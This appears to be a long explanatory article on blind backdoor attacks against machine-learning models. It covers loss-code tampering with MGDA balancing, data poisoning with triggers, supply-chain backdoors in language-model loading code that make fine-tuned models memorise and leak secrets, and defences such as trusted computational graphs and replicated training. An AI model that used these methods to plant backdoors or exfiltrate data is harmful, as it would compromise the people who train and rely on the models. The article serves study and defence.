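# Blind backdoor attacks on machine-learning models

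## What makes a backdoor attack blind

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in an image or a phrase in a text. On other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. In a blind backdoor attack, the attacker cannot test the backdoor on the final system and correct what fails, so they have to settle every detail in advance. How often such attacks can work, and how much the lack of testing hinders the attacker, depends first of all on how models learn.

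### Training, triggers and two measurements

A model is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Most backdoor research concerns supervised training, which starts from inputs paired with correct answers, such as photographs of road signs labeled by type. The training software runs a small batch of inputs through the model and computes the loss, a number measuring how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The software repeats this cycle many times. For a model θ, an input x and a label y, the loss is ℓ = L(θ(x), y) and the gradient is g = ∇ℓ. The simplest update replaces θ with θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate, a step size that the operator sets before training.

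Training does not distinguish a useful regularity from a planted one. Suppose some training photographs of stop signs carry a yellow sticker and the label "80 km/h". Connecting the sticker with that label lowers the loss, so the model will tend to learn the connection. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) shows the danger with almost the same example, in which a self-driving car reads a stop sign as a speed limit because someone has stuck a note on it.

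*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that supports two tasks. On inputs without the trigger, it performs the main task, which the victim wants, and gives the correct label y. On inputs with the trigger, it performs the backdoor task and gives the attacker's label y*. The tasks conflict because they share the same set of possible outputs but require different labels for a triggered input. The attacker often has to add the trigger when the model is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats control over inputs at that stage as a requirement of backdoor attacks. That seems too strict, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe "semantic" triggers that occur in ordinary inputs, such as a certain name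 in a film review.

A backdoor attack is judged by clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's answer. The attacker needs both to be high. A model that answers "80 km/h" to every photograph has a perfect attack success rate, but its owner would soon reject it, while a model with no backdoor has excellent clean accuracy and an attack success rate near zero. The victim does not know the trigger, so they can normally measure only clean accuracy. Accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the backdoor either, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out, because the backdoored model fits the corrupted examples as well as the clean ones. *Follow My Eyes* (2026), which attacks models that predict where people look in a picture,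 sets the same two goals and adds a third, that the attack escape detection.

### What the attacker cannot see

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used "blind" for a narrow case, an attacker who tampers only with training code. This attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely model architectures (the layouts of the network). They do not know the actual training data or settings, cannot watch the code run, never see the resulting model, and cannot revise the code once it is in place. The narrow usage survives: *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still reserves "blind backdoor attacks" for those that add a malicious objective to the loss. Here the word has a wider sense and covers any backdoor attack, by whatever route, whose author fixes it in advance and cannot test it on the final system and adjust it. (The "blind backdoor removal" in Gao and colleagues' review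 is something else: a defender cleans a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor.)

The training data is one of five things the attacker may be unable to see. An attacker who poisons a dataset without seeing it has to guess how many clean examples will counteract the poisoned ones and what those clean examples will look like. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found that their poisoned examples depended heavily on which other examples the victim trained on.

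The training settings affect the attack's success too, even the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that a poisoning attack became weaker, and its effect varied widely between victim models, when the attacker did not know the victim's initial weights. Because a single training run gives little evidence of how well such an attack works, *MetaPoison* (2020) evaluated a poisoning attack on 72 separately trained models at each of three levels of poisoning.

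The attacker also has no access to the finished model, so they can't measure its clean accuracy or the attack's success rate. The victim's defences are a fourth unknown. A filter may delete some of the poisoned examples before training, and the attack fails if too few remain, so Suciu and colleagues had their attack produce more examples than it needed.

The last of the five restrictions is that the attacker cannot see the results of earlier attempts. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) makes this explicit. Its attacker does not know the architecture, loss function or optimisation algorithm, and cannot query the model during training to improve the attack. This restriction probably matters most of the five, because feedback can substitute for knowledge. An attacker who can retry until something works has little need to know the victim's data.

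### Grades of blindness

The blindest attacker runs no tests and relies on general reasoning about how models learn. *Checkerboard* (2026) comes close. Its attacker derives the trigger without seeing any training images, having a model of their own or using numerical optimisation. At that stage they know only that the victim will classify natural images, though they later obtain images of one class to put the trigger on. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) likewise replaces the all-knowing attacker of earlier proofs with one who knows only summary facts, such as the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and a bound on how large the inputs can be.

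An attacker with more resources can train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim model they cannot reach, and test the attack on the surrogate. They remain blind to the real system, and the test's usefulness depends on how closely the surrogate resembles it. In *FRAME*, a method for ranking the risks to a given system, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) observe that partial knowledge of the training data lets an attacker build a closer surrogate, which makes the attack more likely to work on the victim model too.

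An attacker who gets feedback from the victim model is no longer blind. They may query the model between attempts, or receive a copy of it while training continues. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. An attacker who can read or query the model moves after the defender, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. An attacker who relies on attacks transferring from another model must move without seeing the defender's choice, as in a Nash game.

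Gao and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by six points of entry. Blindness hardly arises at two of them, because the attacker has full access to the model when the victim pays the attacker to train it or when the attacker alters a deployed model in memory. The table lists the other four, which include pretrained models and federated learning. A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained for general use and that the victim then fine-tunes, or trains further on their own data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, and a central server combines their updates.

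| Route | What the attacker changes | What stays out of sight | Usual grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tampering | Code that runs during training | Training data, settings, finished model | No testing, or a surrogate if the attacker runs the code on public data | Access to the victim's training results |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | Most of the other data, settings, finished model | No testing, or a surrogate | A victim who retrains regularly and lets outsiders query each version |
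| Poisoned pretrained model | Weights of the model the victim starts from | The victim's fine-tuning data and settings | Surrogate: the attacker can fine-tune copies of the model | A victim who uses the model unchanged, so that the attacker has already tested the final system |
| Federated learning | Updates from one or more participants | Other participants' data, the server's defences | Feedback: participants receive the shared model in every round | An attacker who takes part in only one round |

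An attack's grade of blindness depends on the attacker's situation, and the attack route only makes one grade likely. With a poisoned pretrained model, for instance, the grade depends on what happens after the download. In the version that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies, an unsuspecting developer fine-tunes the downloaded weights on their own data, and the attacker has no part in that step. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker of this type usually needs some knowledge of the later task or its data.

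Experiments on blind attacks can be hard to interpret because the researchers are not blind themselves. If they adjust an attack until it works on a standard dataset and then report its success on that dataset, the attack has benefited from tests that a blind attacker is assumed unable to run.

### Knowledge is not the same as testing

Security researchers more often classify attackers by what they know. The NIST taxonomy distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data, architecture and settings, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system, with gray-box cases in between. It also lists six capabilities that an attacker may have or lack: control of training data, of the model, of test inputs, of labels and of source code, and the ability to query the model. The usual labels do not settle whether an attack is blind, because a black-box attacker in NIST's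 sense may still send queries and learn from the answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that poisoning requires no knowledge of a model's internals, only of the data that its developers are likely to use. *Poison in the Well* (2025) grades its attackers purely by knowledge, from one who knows the architecture and part of the data down to one who knows neither.

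For gray-box attackers, NIST refers to the finer-grained FAIL framework of Suciu and colleagues. It describes an attacker along four dimensions: the Features of the input they can read, the learning Algorithm they assume, the training Instances (examples) they hold, and their Leverage, meaning the features they can modify. The first three determine how good a surrogate model the attacker can build. The framework therefore allows a direct comparison between the success the attacker sees on the surrogate and the attack's actual success on the victim.

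Suciu and colleagues made that comparison with StingRay, a poisoning attack that is related to backdoor attacks but is not one, because it targets one chosen input and uses no trigger. They ran 1,717 attacks on a detector of malicious Android apps. When the attacker knew 60% of the features, 77% of the attacks succeeded on the surrogate and 12% on the victim. When the attacker knew 20% of the features, the success rates were 79% and 3%. With full knowledge, the rate was 50% on both. Testing on the surrogate therefore misled the poorly informed attackers, whose attacks appeared more successful than those of the fully informed attacker but succeeded less often on the victim.

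Surrogate estimates are not always this far off. On an image classifier, with 39% of the features hidden from the attacker, perceived success was 87% and actual success was 63%. Even when the attacker had full knowledge and copied the victim's training, perceived success was 78% and actual success was 70%, a gap the researchers traced to randomness in the training software.

### The difference in symbols

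Let P be a training pipeline, meaning the data, code, architecture, settings and random numbers that together produce a model. Let S(a, P) be the attack success rate when the attacker uses attack a on pipeline P, counted as zero if clean accuracy falls so far that the victim would reject the model. A blind attacker does not know P. They have only a range of pipelines they consider possible, with a probability for each, and the best they can do is pick the attack with the highest average over that range:

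blind value = maxₐ E[S(a, P)]

A testing attacker tries B variants a₁, …, a_B on the actual pipeline and keeps the best. Each try is a test run, one full cycle of training and measurement. Their average result is

tested value = E[max(S(a₁, P), …, S(a_B, P))]

The only change is that the attacker now chooses after P has had its effect. If the blind attacker's pick is among the B variants, the tested value cannot be lower, because the best variant on each pipeline is at least as good as that pick. The two values are equal when the same variant is best on every possible pipeline. Testing raises success only to the extent that the best choice depends on something the blind attacker could not know.

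Suppose each variant succeeds on either 90% or 10% of triggered inputs, with equal chance. An attacker who picks a variant without testing averages 50%. If the attacker tests two variants with independent outcomes and keeps the better one, at least one reaches 90% with probability 3/4, so the average rises to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. Testing three variants gives 80% and testing five gives 87.5%, so each further test adds less than the one before. If the two variants always work or fail together, the average stays at 50%.

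A surrogate falls in between. Suppose each test correctly classifies a variant as good or bad with probability q, independently of the other test, and the attacker breaks ties at random. The average with two variants is then 30% + 40% × q. A perfect test (q = 1) gives 70%, a test that is right three times in four gives 60%, and a test no better than a coin toss (q = 0.5) gives 50%. The same formula applies to tests on the victim's own pipeline if the final training run draws fresh random numbers, because a variant that worked in the test may then fail in the final run.

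Blindness also changes which attack is worth choosing. If the toy case included another variant that succeeded on 60% of triggered inputs whatever the pipeline, a blind attacker should choose it over the erratic variants, which average 50%. An attacker who could test two erratic variants and keep the better one should do that instead, for an average of 70%. A blind attacker thus has reason to prefer attacks that are insensitive to the details of training, or that adjust themselves during training, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code attack does.

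## Experiments that tamper with the training code

The narrow sense of "blind" comes from an attack on training code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov presented at USENIX Security in 2021. Their attacker gets no feedback, so the experiments are a good first test of how much an attack can achieve without it.

The attacker changes one part of the victim's software, the function that computes the loss. Many organisations get this function from a public library, and the attacker hides the change there. The organisations run the library on their own data and machines, then check the resulting model's accuracy. Gao and colleagues judged that this type of attack has the widest range of victims of any in their review, because it tampers with low-level code in a shared library.

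Loss code is also a good place to hide an attack because it legitimately needs the model, the inputs and the correct labels, which are all the attack requires, and it returns a single number that few people could recognise as wrong. Users often don't check outside code either. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) cites a survey in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted to using such code without inspecting it by hand.

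### Making poisoned examples during training

An attacker who cannot see the training data cannot prepare poisoned examples that resemble it, so the attack code makes them from whatever data the victim supplies. It uses two small functions. The input synthesizer μ takes a training input x and returns a copy with the trigger added, x* = μ(x). The label synthesizer ν returns the label the attacker wants for that copy, y* = ν(x, y). ν can return the same label every time, as in the simplest backdoor, or compute a new one from the correct label y.

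For each batch that it attacks, the code first computes the main-task loss, ℓₘ = L(θ(x), y), exactly as honest code would. It then runs the triggered copies through the same model and computes a backdoor loss, ℓᵦ = L(θ(x*), y*). Finally it returns a weighted sum of the two:

ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓᵦ

The attack leaves the rest of the training software unchanged. That software computes the gradient of this sum and updates the model's weights as usual, which trains the model on both tasks. The poisoned examples exist only in memory, so a victim who inspects the dataset will find nothing wrong with it.

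Tampering with the training code involves much less guesswork than poisoning an unseen dataset, because the code can add the trigger to copies of the inputs in proportion to the size of each batch. The attacker must still know what kind of input the model takes and what its outputs mean, and must choose a trigger that stands out in that domain. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that white pixels would be a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic.

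### Balancing the two losses

The coefficients α₀ and α₁ are harder to choose. If α₁ is too small, the model does not learn the backdoor. If it is too large, accuracy on the main task falls and the victim may discard the model. The right balance depends on the gradients of the two losses, which depend on the data, the architecture, the settings and how far training has progressed. A blind attacker must either fix the values in advance without knowing any of these or write code that chooses them during training.

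Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took the second course, using the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, had adapted this method to deep networks so that one model could learn several legitimate tasks. Write g₁ for the gradient of the main-task loss and g₂ for the gradient of the backdoor loss. At each step, MGDA finds the non-negative coefficients, summing to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

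minimise ‖α₀g₁ + α₁g₂‖² subject to α₀ + α₁ = 1 and α₀, α₁ ≥ 0

Jean-Antoine Désidéri proved in 2012 that a small step against the shortest combination of the two tasks' gradients lowers both losses, unless that combination is zero, in which case no small step can improve both tasks at once.

A case with only two model weights shows how this works. Let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2). The gradients conflict, since the first component pulls in opposite directions. For two tasks there is an exact formula:

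α₀ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. Here g₂ − g₁ = (−2, 2), so α₀ = 6/8 = 0.75 and α₁ = 0.25. The combined gradient is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (−1, 2) = (0.5, 0.5).

A small gradient-descent step with learning rate η lowers each task's loss by about η times the dot product of the combined gradient and that task's own gradient. For the combined gradient (0.5, 0.5), the dot product is 0.5 with both g₁ and g₂, so both tasks improve at the same rate. Equal coefficients of 0.5 would instead give (0, 1), whose dot product is 0 with g₁ and 2 with g₂, so the backdoor task would improve quickly while the main task made no progress.

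Coefficients that are ideal for one training pipeline can do damage in another, so the attacker can't rely on writing 0.75 and 0.25 into the code. Suppose that on another victim's data the backdoor gradient has the same direction but is ten times as long, g₂ = (−10, 20). The fixed coefficients now give (−1.75, 5), whose dot product with g₁ is −1.75, so each step makes the main task worse. MGDA recomputes the coefficients as about 0.98 and 0.02, which gives a combined gradient of roughly (0.77, 0.42) and again improves both tasks.

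MGDA's guarantee covers one small step, computed on one batch, and does not ensure that training will end with a strong backdoor. If the shortest combination reaches zero early, the model may be stuck at a compromise that suits the victim much better than the attacker. Sener and Koltun note that such a stopping point may not even be Pareto optimal, so other weights might improve one task without worsening the other. MGDA also uses only the triggered copies that the code makes. If those differ from the triggers the model later receives, nothing in the training loop will reveal the mismatch. MGDA therefore replaces only the feedback about how the two tasks compete, and the attacker still has to guess the rest.

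### What the backdoored models did

The experiments covered four main tasks, with triggers ranging from a single pixel to a person's name. In the table, each arrow goes from the result for the model without the backdoor to the result for the model with it. Backdoor accuracy is another name for the attack success rate.

| Main task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
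|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Always answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Object recognition, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | Always answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Object recognition, fine-tuned | Single pixel | Always answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Object recognition, fine-tuned | Physical toy | Always answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
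| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting people in a photograph | Pixel pattern | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Rating film reviews as positive or negative | The name "Ed Wood" | Always answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The object-recognition tests used ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet18, a fairly small image network. In the single-pixel attack, one of the network's roughly 50,000 input pixels was enough to determine its answer. For the physical trigger, the attack code painted coloured rectangles onto training images instead of using pictures of the toy. No ImageNet backdoor reduced main-task accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points, a loss that a victim with no clean model for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

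The "calculator" experiment shows that a backdoor can do more than force one fixed answer. The model reads an image of two handwritten digits as a number, so 7 and 3 make 73. With one trigger in the image it gives the sum, 10, and with another it gives the product, 21. The attacker doesn't need to know the images, because the label synthesizer can calculate both answers from the correct label. The 1% baseline for multiplication is expected, because the two-digit number equals the product only for 00. For addition, a model without the backdoor would give the sum whenever the first digit is 0, or about one time in ten.

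Covert face identification was the least successful backdoor. The model's main task was to count the people in a photograph, and the trigger switched it to recognising particular individuals. It succeeded on 62% of triggered inputs, well above the 4% baseline but far less often than the other backdoors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered 62% high for a small dataset and a network not designed to identify faces. The attack also needs more information than the others, because the main-task labels give only the number of people and the code must get their identities from somewhere else. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can hide a second, privacy-violating task, but weaker evidence that a fully blind attacker could easily add one.

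The film-review backdoor is perhaps the most troubling in practice, because the attacker does nothing once the model is in use. Anyone who writes a scathing review that names Ed Wood, a director known for very bad films, activates the backdoor, and the model rates the review as positive. The baseline is as high as 53% because a classifier without the backdoor rates about half of all reviews as positive.

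These experiments were easier than a real attack in two ways. Most of them started from pretrained weights, so the model had already learned much of what the main task required. The researchers also knew the datasets and architectures, which their imagined attacker would not. In the ImageNet run from scratch, for example, the attack code stayed inactive until the main-task loss fell below a preset threshold, which was easy to choose because ImageNet training follows a familiar schedule. The researchers designed an automatic alternative that detects when the loss levels off, which would suit a blind attacker better.

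### How much the balancing adds, and what it costs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with fixed coefficients on the calculator task. Main-task accuracy was 96.04% with MGDA and 94.48% with fixed coefficients. They report an advantage of "at least 3%", but these figures differ by 1.56 percentage points, which means about 28% fewer errors with MGDA. The fixed-coefficient model was about 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the model with no backdoor. That loss is noticeable on an easy task, but many victims would probably still have accepted the model.

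Later research on ordinary multi-task learning gives further reason to doubt that balancing the losses is essential. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that simply adding up the task losses matched or beat complex optimisers on popular benchmarks when training also used standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. It suggests that many of the specialised methods work partly as regularisers. But the blind attacker does not control how the victim regularises the model, and cannot check whether a plain sum has worked.

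*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, a 2025 comparison, took coefficients that specialised optimisers had found and held them fixed. The results could be competitive, but they could also be unstable. With one set of coefficients, the summary score ranged from about −50% to −95%. Such a spread is a particular problem for a blind attacker, who cannot discard the bad results. MGDA therefore seems worth using as a precaution, even if a fixed sum would often have been enough.

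The attack requires more computation and memory than normal training. A normal training step uses a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The attack adds a forward pass for the triggered inputs, and MGDA needs a separate backward pass for each loss. Sener and Koltun note that computing a gradient for every task multiplies training time by roughly the number of tasks. Their shortcut is for networks whose tasks share a common core but have separate output layers, whereas both tasks in these backdoor attacks use the same outputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could reduce both the added computation and memory use by attacking only some batches or only the later part of training, since a backdoor task is usually easier to learn than the main one.

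Chen and Pattabiraman measured how much a related attack slows training. As in a blind backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training code but cannot observe the training. The aim is membership inference, or finding out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. The tampered code makes the model memorise secret inputs, and the model's answers to those inputs later reveal whether the record was used. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified more than 99% of the training records on average, and model accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training time rose from 85.4 to 165 minutes, an increase of 93%. A faster version of the attack took 108.2 minutes, about 27% more than normal training.

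Chen and Pattabiraman argue that victims would struggle to notice the longer running time, because running times also vary with hardware and system load. This is plausible for someone running a downloaded script for the first time, but less so for an organisation that trains similar models every week. If the bill for a large training run nearly doubled, people would surely ask why.

### The objection from adversarial patches

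Models trained without tampering are already easy to fool, so an attacker may have little reason to corrupt one. An adversarial patch is a pattern, often printable, that makes a trained model misclassify almost any image containing it. The attacker computes the pattern from the finished model and leaves the model unchanged. A sticker that makes a model label every photograph containing it "hen" has much the same effect as the ImageNet backdoors, and the attacker doesn't need to compromise a software library.

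Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that backdoors and adversarial patches are closely related, and they criticize most backdoor research for ignoring the connection. But they argue that backdoors can do things patches cannot. A backdoor trigger can be as small as one pixel, whereas a patch has to be large enough to outweigh the rest of the image. A backdoor can also work without any change to the input, as with the film reviews. And it can switch the model to a different task, as with the calculator and the face identifier, while a patch usually just produces a wrong answer.

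The reply is convincing for the last three rows of the table. It is weaker for the nine-pixel pattern and the toy, where the attacker wants a fixed wrong label and has to put something in the picture anyway. Computing a patch also requires the trained model or a good surrogate, whereas the code attacker picks the trigger before the model exists and training then fits the model to it. This is a real advantage for an attacker who can never see the model, but a patch may well be easier for one who can see it or query it freely.

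### Existing defences and the trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their attack against three classes of defence: methods that search for a trigger by altering inputs, methods that look for anomalies in how the model makes its decisions, and methods that limit the influence of unusual examples during training. When adapted to each class, the attack succeeded against all three and lowered main-task accuracy by 0 to 0.9 percentage points. However, the researchers knew which defences they faced, and a real blind attacker would have to guess.

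"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" proposes a defence against the code attack itself. When a model processes a batch, the training software records each operation and how the operations connect. The software uses this record, called the computational graph, to calculate gradients. Unmodified loss code for these tasks sends the batch through the model once. The attack also sends triggered inputs through, which adds another branch to the graph. The model's developers would publish a signed copy of the expected graph, and the victim's software would compare the actual graph with it. The comparison has to continue throughout training because the malicious code may be inactive at first.

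The proposal assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and cannot tamper with the trusted graph. The loss code has access to the model and the inputs but does not control the optimiser or the training settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledged that code able to alter the model without altering the graph would escape detection, but said they knew of no effective way to write it. Any legitimate change to the architecture or the loss also changes the graph, so someone has to review and sign a new version each time, which would be a considerable burden in a research project whose code changes every day.

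Chen and Pattabiraman later questioned whether the extra forward pass is a reliable sign of an attack. A variant of their own attack needs no extra pass, and it still identified 99.82% of training records at the same false-positive rate, with an accuracy loss of 1.1 points. This weakens the defence but does not defeat it, because their main attack also adds a layer to the model, which a strict comparison with a clean graph would reveal. Versions that leave the architecture unchanged are less effective, so checking against the trusted graph might still limit an attacker to a weaker attack.

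In July 2026, *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) challenged the second assumption. It considered a malicious extension to the runtime, the software layer that optimises and executes the graph. Many runtimes accept outside extensions so that they can support different kinds of chip. A malicious extension can change values while the model trains, so the victim can no longer trust the runtime to report the graph accurately. When an accomplice also planted specially marked examples in the training data, one poisoned example was enough for an attack success rate above 97% on three image datasets, including ImageNet.

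Rahaman and colleagues say that the blind code attack, unlike theirs, cannot react to the live state of training. This seems overstated, because the 2021 code uses MGDA to read the gradients at every step and adjust the loss accordingly. Their runtime extension differs in that it can observe and change much more. In both attacks, the author has to settle the code's behaviour in advance and never sees the victim's training.

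Trials of the trusted graph itself are hard to find. Chen and Pattabiraman wrote in 2024 that they knew of no direct defence against code poisoning in general. In April 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues wrote in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that existing frameworks still did not monitor the shape of the graph. The closest successors adopt parts of the idea and mostly guard against other attackers.

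*ShadowLogic* (2025) recommends hashing or signing a model's entire graph and keeping a public registry of approved versions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes. This check is meant to detect edits made to the graph after training. It would not catch the 2021 attack, which hides the backdoor in the weights and leaves the model with an ordinary graph.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies hashing to training itself. A client gives the same job to several computing providers. If their results differ, the system narrows the dispute down to one training step, then to one operation within that step, and a referee repeats just that operation. Honest providers must therefore get bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware, which required special software that slowed a Llama model with about a billion weights by roughly 60%. Even with the client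 paying at least two providers, Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of ordinary training, while they estimate that cryptographic proofs cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation they certify.

A cheaper approach is to repeat parts of the training at several providers and look for model updates that stand out. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, identified 99.6% of malicious providers this way when half the providers were planting backdoors. They assume that malicious providers do not collude, and their work does not cover backdoors in the software itself.

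*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines statistics about the gradients with spot checks that rerun randomly chosen stretches of training. It was tested on three networks with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights, far fewer than ResNet18 has. The system rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining. The tests covered reversed gradients, wrong labels and fabricated runs, but not a malicious loss function.

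Verde, replicated training and SciCheck share a weakness against the 2021 attack because they verify only that a provider ran the agreed program faithfully. If that program includes a poisoned library, every honest provider will plant the same backdoor, the results will match, and the checks will pass. A trusted graph could help because it specifies what the program should compute. But it helps only if a person or tool examined the specification for malicious loss code before signing it, and victims find such code hard to recognise.

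### From small classifiers to current language models

ResNet18 has about 12 million weights, and all the 2021 experiments used models that pick an answer from a fixed list. These results cannot show that the attack would work on a model that has billions of weights, writes text and is trained in several stages. The attack could work better on such a model, which has more room for a hidden task, or it could work worse, because the developers may watch the training more closely, use their own loss code, and follow the initial training with further stages that could weaken a backdoor.

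Li and colleagues provide some evidence on models of intermediate size. Many language models, including nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face, come with custom code that users have to run to load them. In Li and colleagues' attack, the publisher of a model hides malicious logic in this code. A victim then fine-tunes the model on private data, on machines with no outside connection. During training, the code finds secrets such as passwords for online services and makes the model memorise them. After the victim puts the model into service, the attacker retrieves the secrets by sending it trigger queries.

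This attacker is blind during training and cannot revise the code afterwards. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the attack recovered more than 98% of the planted secrets exactly in each of three tasks, and main-task scores fell by less than 3% compared with clean fine-tuning. It also worked on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, although main-task scores fell by up to 6% in one case. With more secrets to store, the 8-billion-weight model recovered 85% of them and the 3-billion-weight model 67%, which supports the idea that bigger models have more room for hidden tasks. Training took 13.8% longer and needed 0.55% more memory, a much smaller overhead than in Chen and Pattabiraman's main experiment.

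Li and colleagues also tried to catch the attack by inspecting the code. Four automatic scanners raised no alerts. In 30 audits by two recent AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither model recognised the backdoor, and both mistook the suspicious parts for unusual engineering. One defence, differentially private training, did cut the attack's success rate to zero. It limits how much any single example can influence the model, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. The attacker's code runs inside the training process, so it might be able to switch this protection off.

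The attacker in this experiment publishes the model and can rehearse the attack on a copy of it, which the 2021 attacker could not do. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what someone could achieve by tampering with a general-purpose library without knowing which models it will train. The researchers also used artificial secrets that they had inserted themselves, although the part of the code that finds secrets performed well on real emails too.

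None of these experiments covers the initial training of a large language model. A single run of that kind can occupy thousands of chips for months, so even a modest slowdown would be expensive enough to investigate. All of the experiments took place in laboratories. Attackers have compromised real machine-learning software packages, but Chen and Pattabiraman knew of no study that had tested a code-poisoning attack outside a laboratory, and they doubt that anyone could do so without strong controls to protect the software's users.

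## Experiments that poison data for classifiers

An attacker who can only contribute training examples has less control than one who tampers with the training code. They must prepare the examples before training starts, and the victim's unmodified training code does nothing to balance the main task against the backdoor task. Even so, researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers with a few dozen poisoned examples among many thousands, and sometimes with fewer than ten.

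### Why a few examples can be enough

In the simplest kind of classifier, each class has its own vector of weights, and the class's score is the dot product of those weights with the input x. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. A training step on an example labeled t changes the weights of class t by

Δwₜ = η(1 − p)x

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model currently gives to t. Suppose an attacker adds the same trigger δ to pictures of many different things and labels them all t, so that each input becomes x + δ. The ordinary contents of the pictures vary, and clean examples with similar contents and correct labels pull the weights back. The trigger is the same every time and no clean example contradicts it, so its contributions add up. The factor 1 − p also favours the attacker. Until the model has learned the trigger, it considers the false label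 very unlikely, and each poisoned example pushes the weights almost as hard as any example can.

Deep networks compute their own features instead of scoring raw pixels, but training similarly teaches them to use a consistent clue. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the architecture, as long as the network can detect the trigger and clean data rarely contains it.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found that a backdoored network for reading handwritten digits had some first-layer filters, which detect small visual patterns, dedicated to the trigger. In a traffic-sign detector, three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present. For each of the 90 pairs of true and false digits, at least 99.91% of triggered images received the false label. Poisoned images making up 10% of the training data were enough. The traffic-sign models classified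 90% to 94% of stop signs with trigger stickers as speed-limit signs.

The victim in that study had hired the attacker to do the training, so the attacker was not blind. When training failed to converge, Gu and colleagues changed the step size or the batch size and retrained. The backdoor was much weaker in the one experiment where the attacker could not see the final model. After a user retrained the American traffic-sign detector on Swedish signs, the trigger lowered its accuracy only from 74.9% to 61.6%.

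### An attacker who knows neither the model nor the data

Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied an attacker without those advantages in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for someone else, perhaps a colleague with access to more rooms. They can add a few images to the training set but know nothing about the model or the other images. The experiments used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, and the researchers made the poisoned images from a separate part of the collection.

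The smallest attack used five slightly noisy copies of one photograph, labeled as another person. It succeeded in all ten repetitions, but the backdoor responds only to that photograph and close variants of it. Triggers that work on anyone's face, such as a pair of glasses or a faint pattern over the whole picture, took more images. The table gives results for two victim networks. One was trained from scratch. The other had every layer except the last pretrained on clean faces, and its last layer was trained on the poisoned data.

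| Trigger | Network trained from scratch | Network with pretrained layers |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph with slight noise | 5 poisons: 100% | 5 poisons: 100% |
| Faint random pattern | 115 poisons: 97% | 11 poisons: 99.9% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture | 230 poisons: 96% | 1,154 poisons: 93% |
| Purple sunglasses | 57 poisons: about 90% | 115 poisons: 86% |

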